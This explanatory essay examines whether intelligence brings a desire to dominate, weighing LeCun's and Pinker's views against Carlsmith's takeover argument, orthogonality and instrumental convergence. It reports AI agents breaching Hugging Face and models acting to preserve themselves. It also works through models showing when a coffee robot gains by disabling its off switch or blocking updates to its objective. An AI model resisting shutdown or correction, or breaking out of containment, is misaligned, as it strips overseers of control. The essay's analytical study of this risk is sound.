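# Does intelligence bring a desire to dominate? The arguments, the human evidence and the bearing on AI risk

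## What is being asked, and why it matters for AI risk

Some researchers believe that future AI systems could take control of the world from people. Others answer that this fear confuses being intelligent with wanting to dominate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind today's AI), told the Financial Times that intelligence has "nothing to do with a desire to dominate", even among humans. He offered Albert Einstein as evidence (quoted in Thought Shrapnel's *AI, domination, and moral character*). The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something."

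The dispute divides people who built the field together. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply worried about AI risk. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about a series of incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He replied that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that their makers had built leaky sandboxes (the sealed-off environments meant to contain such systems). His explanation is about as consistent with the worry as with his reassurance, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems while doing a task has shown no wish to dominate anyone but has still gone where its makers did not want it to go.

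### Four questions

Much of the argument goes astray because people treat four questions as one.

1. Among people, do the more intelligent want to dominate more?
2. Does intelligence itself produce a desire to dominate, in any creature or machine that has enough of it?
3. Would an intelligent agent without that desire still seek power, as a means to something else?
4. Does intelligence make an agent able to dominate, whether or not it wants to?

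Psychologists can use tests and surveys to study whether intelligence and the desire to dominate go together in people. Such studies can't settle whether intelligence itself produces the desire, because everyone who takes part also has a primate's brain and was raised among other people. The question of whether an intelligent system would seek power as a means to other goals belongs partly to philosophy and mathematics, and partly to experiments on AI systems.

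Whether intelligence makes an agent able to dominate is another separate question. In *We're told to fear robots*, a book excerpt in Popular Science, Pinker distinguishes the fallacy of mistaking intelligence for motivation from the fallacy of mistaking it for a limitless power to solve any problem. Against the second, he quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a faster chip for itself but then needs a factory, energy and imported materials to make it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith takes the danger much more seriously than Pinker does, but in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) he raises a similar doubt about one popular analogy. People often say that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

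LeCun's reassurances draw on more than one of these answers. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he predicted that even if AI systems outdo people at research, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs a doctoral student. This is a forecast about who will have control, and it would need support even if everyone agreed that machines have no desire to rule.

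### The terms

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and find effective ways to reach goals. The opposing sides define it similarly. Pinker defines it as the ability to use novel means to attain a goal. LeCun reduces it to predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, in a podcast interview reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Psychologists measure human intelligence with cognitive tests, and most of their studies use general mental ability, which is what scores on different tests have in common.

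Carlsmith counts planning, learning, deducing and remembering as intelligence, but not success at achieving objectives. This restriction is useful because anyone who includes success in the definition assumes, before looking at any evidence, that more intelligence makes an agent better able to dominate.

A restaurant kitchen illustrates the other terms. One cook has used her intelligence to work out how to get sixty plates to the tables in an hour. The others watch how she does it and ask her advice, so she has prestige, which is rank or influence that people grant freely because they value someone's skill or knowledge. The head chef gets his way because he shouts and can cut anyone's shifts, so he has dominance, which is rank or influence that a person gains by force, threat or assertiveness. (As a personality trait, dominance is the tendency to take charge and impose one's will.) If he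 would keep ordering people about even when it did the restaurant no good, because he likes having them under him, then he has a drive to dominate, which is a desire for control over others for its own sake.

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against the wishes of others. The owner has power despite seldom being at the restaurant, because he or she can change the menu, replace the staff or close the place, whatever the cooks think. Power-seeking is any action to gain or keep power, whether for its own sake or as a means. The clever cook is power-seeking when she asks for the keys and the purchasing budget so that she can buy better fish, even though she may hate giving orders.

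The distinction between dominance and prestige goes back to *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001). Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, while prestige rests on deference that people give freely. The paper argues that people defer to the skilled in order to stay near them and learn. *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich) reviews the research since then. People fear and avoid dominant individuals but admire and approach prestigious ones. One person can hold both kinds of rank, however. A respected leader attracts followers, which gives the leader the means to punish the disloyal. Fame can also bring money and office, and with them control over other people's rewards and penalties. A study that only records who holds high positions therefore cannot show whether they got there through dominance or prestige.

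LeCun has blurred the distinction between wanting prestige and wanting to dominate. At a conference in India in February 2026, he traced the human desire for domination to our being social animals who "crave prestige", according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). But a person could crave admiration without wanting to control anyone.

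Most of the evidence about people consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1 they move in perfect step, at -1 one falls exactly as the other rises, and at 0 they have no linear relation. A small correlation is weaker than it may seem. If two measures each follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.2, about 56 percent of people who are above average on one are above average on the other, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation. Einstein's example shows that brilliance can come without a hunger for power, but one such case is compatible with any correlation short of a perfect one.

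A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Suppose people with higher test scores more often run companies. Their ability may have won them the job. Or well-off parents may have paid for good schools and also made the right introductions, so that neither ability nor position caused the other. Years of running a company might even improve whatever the tests measure. Any of these could produce the same correlation, and the correlation would not show that these people had wanted to be in charge.

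### The argument for takeover risk

Carlsmith made the most careful case for worry. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), even the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic, treats it as a leading formulation. Carlsmith's six premises reduce to four steps: people build capable, goal-directed systems; some of those systems have goals their makers did not intend; some of these seek power over people; and people fail to stop them.

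Carlsmith means systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. In 2021 he thought that existing AI lacked the planning, the strategic awareness or both, but he expected builders to have strong reasons to add them, since so much useful work seems to need them. This link in the argument depends on engineering and money, and none of the four questions bears on it.

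AI systems can acquire unintended goals when developers reward them for a stand-in for what they want, as often happens, and the system learns the stand-in. Thorstad recounts the case of a simulated agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. If intelligence itself produced a desire to dominate, every sufficiently capable system would end up with at least one goal its developers never chose, however carefully they trained it. If it does not, systems won't acquire a bad goal that way, but they could still acquire one from a poorly chosen reward.

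The question about power as a means is whether such a system would then seek power. Carlsmith's answer relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, including power. He mentions in a footnote that an AI might come to value power for its own sake, but sets the possibility aside. The most fully worked-out argument for takeover risk therefore doesn't depend on a drive to dominate, so it isn't refuted if LeCun and Pinker are right that machines will lack one.

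Thorstad objects to a different step in the takeover argument. He writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, power could be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. Even if the agent did pursue power, that would fall well short of what the takeover argument requires, which is that it pursue so much that humanity loses control for good.

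The final step in the argument is that people fail to stop the system, which depends largely on whether intelligence makes an agent able to dominate. Carlsmith singles out power-seeking from the other ways AI could go wrong because a capable agent with plans of its own might work against the people trying to switch it off. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. The argument also requires such behaviour to grow from costly accidents (he sets a mark at a trillion dollars of damage) to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. It fails at this step if intelligence gives an agent little control over the physical world and over armed and suspicious humans. Carlsmith put the chance of all the premises being true by 2070 at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later. He presents these as rough personal estimates, and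 since each premise is conditional on the ones before it, doubt about any one of them lowers the overall probability.

Whether more intelligent people want to dominate more is not part of any of these links. The answer is only indirect evidence on whether intelligence produces the desire, because if it did, one would expect more intelligent people to have more of it. Finding no correlation would count against intelligence as the source of the desire. It would not weaken the concern that an AI's goals could go wrong in training or that it could seek power as a means to other goals, since neither depends on a humanlike desire.

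Human evidence also covers a narrow range of minds. Bostrom argues that in the space of all possible minds, Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, are close neighbours. A pattern found among humans may not hold for minds very different from ours. Even a positive correlation between intelligence and the desire for control in humans would do little to show that intelligent machines would seek control. Clever people might want it because of their primate ancestry, or because teachers kept telling them they were born to lead, and a machine need not share either history.

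### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom also named the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. On this view, an extremely intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

Bostrom allows exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible in principle, so it does not imply that all goals are equally likely or that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system the goal they intend. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at means-ends reasoning. An agent could plan very well without grasping objective moral truths, so their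 existence would not refute him.

Both main camps accept the orthogonality thesis, though not always by name. Pinker writes that goals are extraneous to intelligence. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argue in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that intelligence supplies the means and never the goal. Among those who take the danger seriously, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) lists orthogonality as one of the premises behind the argument for catastrophe in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

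Pinker and Tarsney draw opposite lessons from the idea that intelligence brings no goals with it. Pinker reasons that it therefore brings no wish to conquer, so the fear of AI domination has no basis. Tarsney argues that it also brings no concern for human welfare or aversion to power, so an AI's makers have to instil these some other way. He is not sure how hard that will be. Bostrom is as firm as LeCun in warning against reading human passions into machines. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as though an alien would be attracted to humans. The camps therefore disagree mostly about whether an agent without a desire to dominate would seek power anyway, and whether people could stop it.

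Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that orthogonality applies to language models, because they take in human values along with knowledge when they learn from human writing. He also argues that any intelligence cut off from values would face the frame problem, where it has too many possibilities to consider and no way of telling which ones matter. He agrees with LeCun, though, that language models have no urge to survive or dominate. His reason is that such urges belong to living things that must keep themselves going.

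Heylighen describes how working systems come about, and Bostrom describes which agents could exist in principle, so their claims conflict less than they appear to. If the argument from the frame problem succeeds, it shows that a working intelligence needs some values to tell what is relevant. It does not show which values, and a system could use bad ones for this purpose.

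## The view that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

If intelligence supplies no goals, an agent's goals must come from somewhere else. Pinker's case against the AI takeover story is largely an account of where human goals came from. He starts from the computational theory of mind, which treats beliefs as a kind of information, thinking as a kind of computation, and motivation as a kind of feedback and control. On this theory, a machine could in principle match or exceed the human mind, but thinking and wanting are separate mechanisms, so an engineer could build a machine that thinks without copying human motives. Pinker writes that nobody had to duplicate the horse to invent the car, and that a device that predicts epidemics doesn't need an urge to attract a mate or avoid rotting meat.

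### Where people got the drive

On this account, humans got their rivalrous goals from natural selection, which is competitive by nature. Pinker writes in Popular Science that reasoning in the human brain therefore "comes bundled" with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, in a mixture that varies from person to person. Despots are products of one primate's history, so their existence doesn't show what intelligent systems in general must be like. A designed mind could just as easily resemble a shmoo, a creature in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat.

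Pinker argues against the inference that because humans are cleverer than other animals and have domesticated or exterminated many of them, a machine cleverer than humans would do the same to us. He replies that jet planes outfly eagles, and nobody expects them to swoop down and seize our cattle. Some people do hold the view he attacks. His 2015 essay was one of many answers to a question that the website Edge put to scientists and writers. In another answer, *I Think, Therefore AI*, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2015) predicted that the thinking machines we make will be like us, "ambitious, hungry for power".

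Pinker attributes this mistake to projection. He argues that writers attach the psychology of the alpha male to intelligence itself, and he finds it telling that few of them imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) explains stories about language models in a similar way. It opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling television audiences how GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a captcha for it, a story the essay calls wildly misleading. Projection may well explain why such stories spread, but it doesn't show that the fear is false, since people can believe something true for a bad reason.

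Pinker also responds to the fear that an AI with no desire for power could still do harm because its goal was badly chosen. For example, it might flood a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He thinks such scenarios are self-refuting because they assume that people would be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that the AI could rewire brains but not work out what its makers meant. He argues that intelligence includes the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions and to balance conflicting goals.

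The point about testing has some merit, but the point about understanding is hard to reconcile with Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, an AI could understand a request perfectly and have no motive to do what the speaker meant, just as a con man understands exactly what his victim wants without intending to provide it.

### Horns and claws

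Zador and LeCun set out the evolutionary part of the case more fully in Scientific American in 2019. They begin with two film computers, HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in *The Terminator*, which turn on people in order to survive. In their view, the impulse to dominate grows out of the survival instinct, which evolution gave even the simplest animals. Intelligence came later as another adaptation that helped animals survive and breed, like horns, sharp claws and the ability to fly. Horns help an animal win a fight without making it want to fight, and Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence likewise doesn't create a drive to dominate by itself.

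They also explain why people so easily confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Among our often violent primate ancestors, they argue, intelligence was key to social dominance, so the two appeared together, though the pattern is different in elephants and orangutans. AI never went through natural selection and never needed a survival instinct. They conclude that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in machines, and that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that a machine could resist its makers without any such instinct.

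They still expect AI to disrupt the economy and to be used in weapons. They can even imagine superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but the robots would be under human command and the blame would be ours. LeCun has kept to the view that the desire to dominate lies in people rather than machines. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that the concentration of power through proprietary AI is a much bigger danger than everything else.

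### The premises

Pinker's argument and the one from Zador and LeCun fit together as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to goals. It does not supply the goals.
2. A drive to dominate is a goal, so an agent that has one got it from something other than its intelligence.
3. People got theirs from natural selection, which favoured those who outdid their rivals.
4. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.
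5. The people who build AI systems will not give them the drive, and will fit safeguards against harm.
6. Nothing else will give them the drive.

Therefore AI systems will not have a drive to dominate, however intelligent they become.

Premises 1 and 2 are conceptual claims that follow from what the words mean, so they can't settle what other properties an intelligent system will have when someone builds one. Motion and heat are different things, for example, but every petrol engine produces both. Similarly, the process that makes an AI system capable could also give it desires, and premise 1 would still be true.

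Premises 3 and 4 are about evolution. The third is a claim about how human motives arose, and biologists can test it against other species. The fourth is true of today's systems in the sense that no population of them has lived, bred and died under the pressures that shaped animals.

Premise 5 is a prediction about what engineers will do, and most of the later debate has been about it. None of the three men states premise 6, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because builders can give a system traits they didn't intend.

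### Why "not evolved" is not enough

Zador and LeCun argue that because AI did not evolve, it has no survival instinct and so no impulse to dominate. This does not follow, because machines can acquire in other ways the features that evolution gave to animals. Flight, for example, is on their own list of adaptations, yet airliners fly because engineers designed them to. Premise 4 therefore shows only that an AI system need not have the drive to dominate. To show that it will not have the drive, the argument has to rely on premises 5 and 6.

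The evolutionary point is better used to argue that a drive to dominate is improbable by default. Most things a mind might want have nothing to do with ruling anyone, so a mind would be unlikely to have this drive unless some process had favoured it. In people, we know that process was evolution. Anyone who expects the same drive in machines ought to name another process that would produce it. This conclusion is weaker than the original claim but still substantial.

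In a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, Bengio considers AI systems that behave as if they wanted to preserve themselves, for example when they find out that a new version will replace them. Nobody gives such a system a survival goal, but instrumental convergence could produce the same behaviour. Imitation may strengthen the tendency, because self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are pervasive themes in the human writing that language models learn from. Models could therefore pick up evolved human drives without having evolved themselves. Human writing is also full of obedience, kindness and hatred of tyrants, and a model might pick up those instead, so imitation doesn't show that a drive to dominate will appear. But the possibility means that premise 6 needs evidence beyond the absence of natural selection.

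### From no drive to a drive to submit

By 2023 LeCun had gone further than saying that AI would lack a drive to dominate. He posted that evolution had hardwired people with drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*). Critics answered that people had used talk of hardwired hierarchy to justify slavery and colonialism. LeCun replied that hierarchies plainly exist in human societies, but that this doesn't make any of them natural or preordained.

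That dispute was about people, and the important change when the argument turns to machines is in its structure. If machines would have no desire to rule simply because they never evolved, nobody would need to build submission into them, though an engineer might still do so as an extra safeguard. But the promise that machines will be submissive depends entirely on premise 5, which concerns what builders will do and whether they can do it.

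LeCun made a similar argument in another post, which The Decoder covered in *'Apex species'*. He had no doubt that AI systems would one day surpass people in every domain, but he said humans would remain the "apex species" because they would set the machines' goals and would design AI to be like a brilliant staff member with no ambition to lead. He added that nobody would design AI to compete with people for the same resources or to have survival as its main aim.

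A drive to submit also leaves open whom the machine submits to. A machine that submits to whoever owns it is no threat to its owner, but it could be a considerable threat to everyone else. LeCun sees this danger, since he worries about a few companies controlling AI, but a drive to submit does nothing to reduce it.

### The guardrail design

LeCun has proposed a specific design for such a system, which he calls objective-driven AI. His slides from a talk at MIT (LeCun, 2023) divide it into modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts what state would follow from a given action. An actor searches through possible sequences of actions, and a cost module scores the predicted futures for each. The system then carries out the sequence with the lowest cost.

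Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the cost as a single number that represents the agent's predicted discomfort. It comes from a hard-wired intrinsic cost that training cannot change and from a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun locates the system's basic drives in the intrinsic cost. For safety, the slides pair the task objective with a guardrail objective that nobody can alter, and the system looks for actions that keep both costs low.

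In symbols, let s(t) be the state of the world at step t and a(t) the action taken then. The world model is a function f that predicts the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

In the simplest version, the system chooses the actions that make this sum as small as possible:

total cost = Σ [ task cost of s(t) + guardrail cost of s(t) ]

Suppose a delivery robot gets one penalty point for each minute it takes, and a guardrail adds 100 points for driving among children. Cutting across a playground takes four minutes, for a total of 104 points. Going round takes seven minutes, for a total of 7, so the robot goes round. It has no desire to be in charge, and it will get one only if somebody writes that desire into the penalties or if control turns out to reduce them.

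LeCun prefers this to the way developers make language models safe. According to the transcript in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, he told a Paris audience that systems should be controllable and safe by design, whereas language models depend on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that developers can cover the common questions this way, but there are always many rarer ones that the training never included, and the system may answer those with nonsense. They were discussing accuracy, but the same gap would affect safety. A guardrail in the cost module applies to every plan the system considers, including plans for situations that nobody foresaw.

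Hinton, who is far more worried than LeCun, said in 2025 that people would be "history" unless AI had something like a maternal instinct towards them. LeCun answered that this was a simplified version of his own proposal, Crest Africa reported. He wanted AI to have hardwired objectives, including submission to humans and empathy, along with simpler rules such as not running people over. He compared these to the instincts of animals. Both men think that somebody has to build concern for people into AI, but they disagree about how likely that is to go well.

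Even a hardwired guardrail can fail, because it depends on what the rest of the system has learned. To avoid running people over, the robot must recognise a person and predict where that person will be, and it can get either wrong. Submission and empathy are harder still to hardwire, because nobody knows how to write "do what this person really wants" as a formula over camera images. The system would have to learn what those words refer to, and if it learned this badly, it would keep following a rule that doesn't match what the person wants.

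The guardrail in the example is only a weight, so a long enough delay can outweigh it. If roadworks stretch the way round to 120 minutes, the robot will drive through the playground, because 104 is less than 120. An engineer could make the guardrail an absolute limit instead, but every trip carries some small risk to somebody, so a robot that may never take any risk could not make any trips.

Meta AI lists damage to the agent itself among the things that count as immediate discomfort in the design. This is sensible, since robots are expensive, but it is also a rudimentary survival instinct. According to the argument from evolution, AI would lack such an instinct because it had not evolved, and the 2019 article treats it as the root of the impulse to dominate. An aversion to damage is very different from a wish to dominate, but it entered the design without natural selection, because an engineer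 had a practical use for it.

### LeCun since he left Meta

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build world models, Observer reported. In September and October he made several public statements against the fear of an AI takeover, partly in reply to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had called for slower development. Most of these statements were about what AI can do rather than what it might want.

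At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, LeCun said that language models are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. He said that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge eventually, but not in the next three years, and that only that kind of AI could bring the dangers Amodei describes. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), which reports his remarks, ends by observing, awkwardly for him, that if language models are too weak to be dangerous because they don't understand the physical world, the models to worry about would seem to be the ones he intends to build.

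That observation is fair. AMI Labs wants to build systems that can anticipate the outcomes of their own actions, plan and reason, perhaps eventually with human-level intelligence. These are much the same abilities that Carlsmith's argument for takeover risk requires. LeCun can reply that his design builds the guardrails and the planning into one system, so nobody can have the planning without the guardrails. But that is reassuring only if the guardrails work. Nor can he rely indefinitely on the argument that AI isn't smart enough yet, because he expects that to change.

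In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) gives three further reasons. He said that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and rule, that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft, and that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. The last reason is surprising from someone who had criticised language models for being safe only through fine-tuning. The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning is good enough for weak systems but inadequate for strong ones, in which case the last reason doesn't show that strong systems will be safe.

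LeCun's remarks on the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents raise a different difficulty. Pinker had found it "bizarre" to think that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along. He wrote that they would need no new moral philosophy, only the common sense that went into food processors and table saws. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable", but he blamed leaky sandboxes and said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Premise 5 is a claim about what engineers will do, so it is not enough that they could prevent such incidents. By LeCun's own account, the engineers of a leading company could have built a sound sandbox in July 2026 and did not.

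### What became of the forecasts

Pinker supported his argument with claims about the state of the technology, most of which have held up poorly. He wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an idea he considered commercially dubious and barely coherent, but OpenAI and DeepMind were already pursuing it. He had good reason to describe the systems of the day as idiot savants, since one captioning program had labelled a picture of an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. He saw no signs of "foom", the runaway self-improvement that some people feared, and he noted in Popular Science that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Nobody can cite a clean record as evidence since the Hugging Face hack, although that was not a takeover of a lab.

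LeCun shares Pinker's objection to the word "general". In a conversation with Manyika, he argues that human intelligence is itself highly specialised, as people's losses to a $30 chess computer show. The objection has little bearing on the danger, though. LeCun says in the same conversation that machines will one day match people in all domains, and such a machine would be just as powerful whether or not people called it general.

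The claim that language models are too limited to threaten anyone has also become less convincing. In Seoul, LeCun maintained that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, but he made exceptions for mathematics and software development. The software exception weakens his argument, because a system that is good at writing software is likely to be good at breaking into it, and Carlsmith lists hacking among the kinds of work that bring power. The limits LeCun stresses are in the physical world. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he told the Seoul audience that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. This gap could well prevent a takeover that required factories and soldiers, but it did not protect Hugging Face.

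These failures do not affect premises 1 to 4, since none of those premises includes a date. They weaken premise 5, which relied on there being plenty of time. Pinker considered an AI so good at pursuing one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it would trample on human safety. He answered that this assumes AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions. In 2015 he joked that human-level AI was still "the standard 15-to-25 years away", as it always had been, a range that begins in 2030. LeCun, the most prominent defender of the view today, now rules out superior intelligence only until the autumn of 2029.

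## The view that power is useful for almost any goal

A woman saving for a yacht and a man saving to open a school both want money, even if neither cares about money itself. Carlsmith's argument requires instrumental convergence, the idea that power and survival are, like money, useful for almost any goal. If that is true, even an AI system with no desire to rule would have a use for them.

### From chess robots to tax returns

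The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument using a chess robot as his example. At a 2008 conference, just after a talk on the ethics of military robots, he warned that even a chess robot could do harm (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009). In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that advanced systems will behave roughly like the rational agents of economics, which choose whatever best serves their utility function (the rule that scores outcomes as better or worse).

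Suppose a robot is scored only on how many games of good chess it plays. It can't play once someone switches it off, so it scores higher by staying on. More computers would let it look further ahead, and copies of itself on other machines could keep playing if the original broke. Omohundro concludes that without special precautions the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while some people at his lectures stood up and screamed at him.

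The robot would also have a reason to protect its goal. It would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), which gives this example, allows a few exceptions. For instance, a system that had become very poor might accept payment for letting a marketer alter its goals.

Bostrom named the claim in 2012 and developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad's remark that he would not rob a bank challenges the inference that agents are likely to pursue something because it would be useful to them.

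Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people file a tax return, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other goals. He also thinks that for software, keeping the same final goal matters more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, provided the others keep pursuing that goal.

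Omohundro defined the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This is compatible with the view of LeCun, who expects engineers to counteract them. Much of the argument since then has been about how hard that is.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of options its designers gave it to search. A chess program searches through chess moves. Guarding its own power cable isn't a chess move, so no amount of computing would lead the program to consider it. This is correct about chess programs, and it shows that Omohundro's robot must have a model of the world that includes the cable. The objection weakens as developers give programs more options. If an AI agent can type commands into a computer connected to the internet, its options include reaching other people's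 servers. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

### The coffee robot

Russell made the same argument with a robot that fetches coffee. In 2019 LeCun shared on Facebook the article in which he and Zador had compared intelligence to horns. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long public argument that followed. One commenter, Elliot Olds, wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, and that LeCun had never addressed this.

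Russell then described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome and the rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. However small that chance is, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that he had not built in hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

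His button always works, and pressing it has no downside. Real sabotage can fail, which affects whether it is worth trying. Suppose the robot scores one point per coffee and nothing for anything else, and that before each delivery there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will switch it off for good. The robot can try to disable the switch before it starts, but the attempt fails with probability q, in which case the owner scraps the robot.

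With one coffee to deliver, the robot succeeds with probability 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − q if it makes the attempt. The attempt pays only when q is below 0.01. With N coffees to deliver, the number it can expect to deliver if it leaves the switch alone is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^N = 99 × (1 − 0.99^N)

and the number it can expect if it makes the attempt is N × (1 − q). For 1,000 coffees the first figure is about 99, because the robot will almost certainly be scrap long before the end. The attempt pays whenever 1,000 × (1 − q) is more than 99, which means whenever q is below about 0.90.

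An engineer can add a penalty for tampering with the switch. The last column gives the smallest penalty, measured in coffees, that would deter a robot whose attempt is certain to work.

| Coffees to deliver | Expected if it leaves the switch alone | Attempt pays if q is below | Penalty needed when q is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 0.37 | 37.2 |
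| 1,000 | 99.0 | 0.90 | 901 |

The robot is the same in every row and it cares about the same thing. Only the length of the job differs.

### LeCun's replies

When Bengio asked LeCun about Russell's point, LeCun answered that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and people can turn it off. He is right about a single errand. Even before the robot finishes, preserving itself is worth only a hundredth of a coffee, which doesn't justify a 2 percent risk of being scrapped. This is a good argument for giving machines small jobs with a clear end, but it doesn't help with a standing order for 1,000 coffees or with Olds's stock trader, whose job never ends.

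He also wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and later in the thread he compared doing so to building cars without brakes. The table partly supports him, since some penalty is large enough for every row. But like the delivery robot's guardrail, the penalty is only a weight, and here a longer job is enough to outweigh it. If the owner sets the penalty at 50, which is ample for 100 coffees, and then extends the contract to 1,000, the safeguard stops working even though nobody has changed it.

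A cautious engineer would set an extremely high penalty for tampering with the switch, or forbid it outright, but would still have to define tampering. A rule against touching the switch doesn't cover locking the kitchen door or persuading the owner to take a long holiday, though both would keep the owner from using it. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to add one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it sufficiently right.

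LeCun next answered that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to a machine's objective later, when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. People do this to one another through education and law, and he thought it would be far easier with machines, because engineers can change their objectives directly. But the chess robot's reason for refusing checkers applies here too. If the owner plans an update that will stop the robot after 100 coffees, the update could mean 900 fewer coffees, which is a worse outcome by the robot's present objective. The robot therefore has as much reason to block the update as to disable the switch. Direct access to a machine's objective is an advantage over laws and schools only while the machine can't prevent it.

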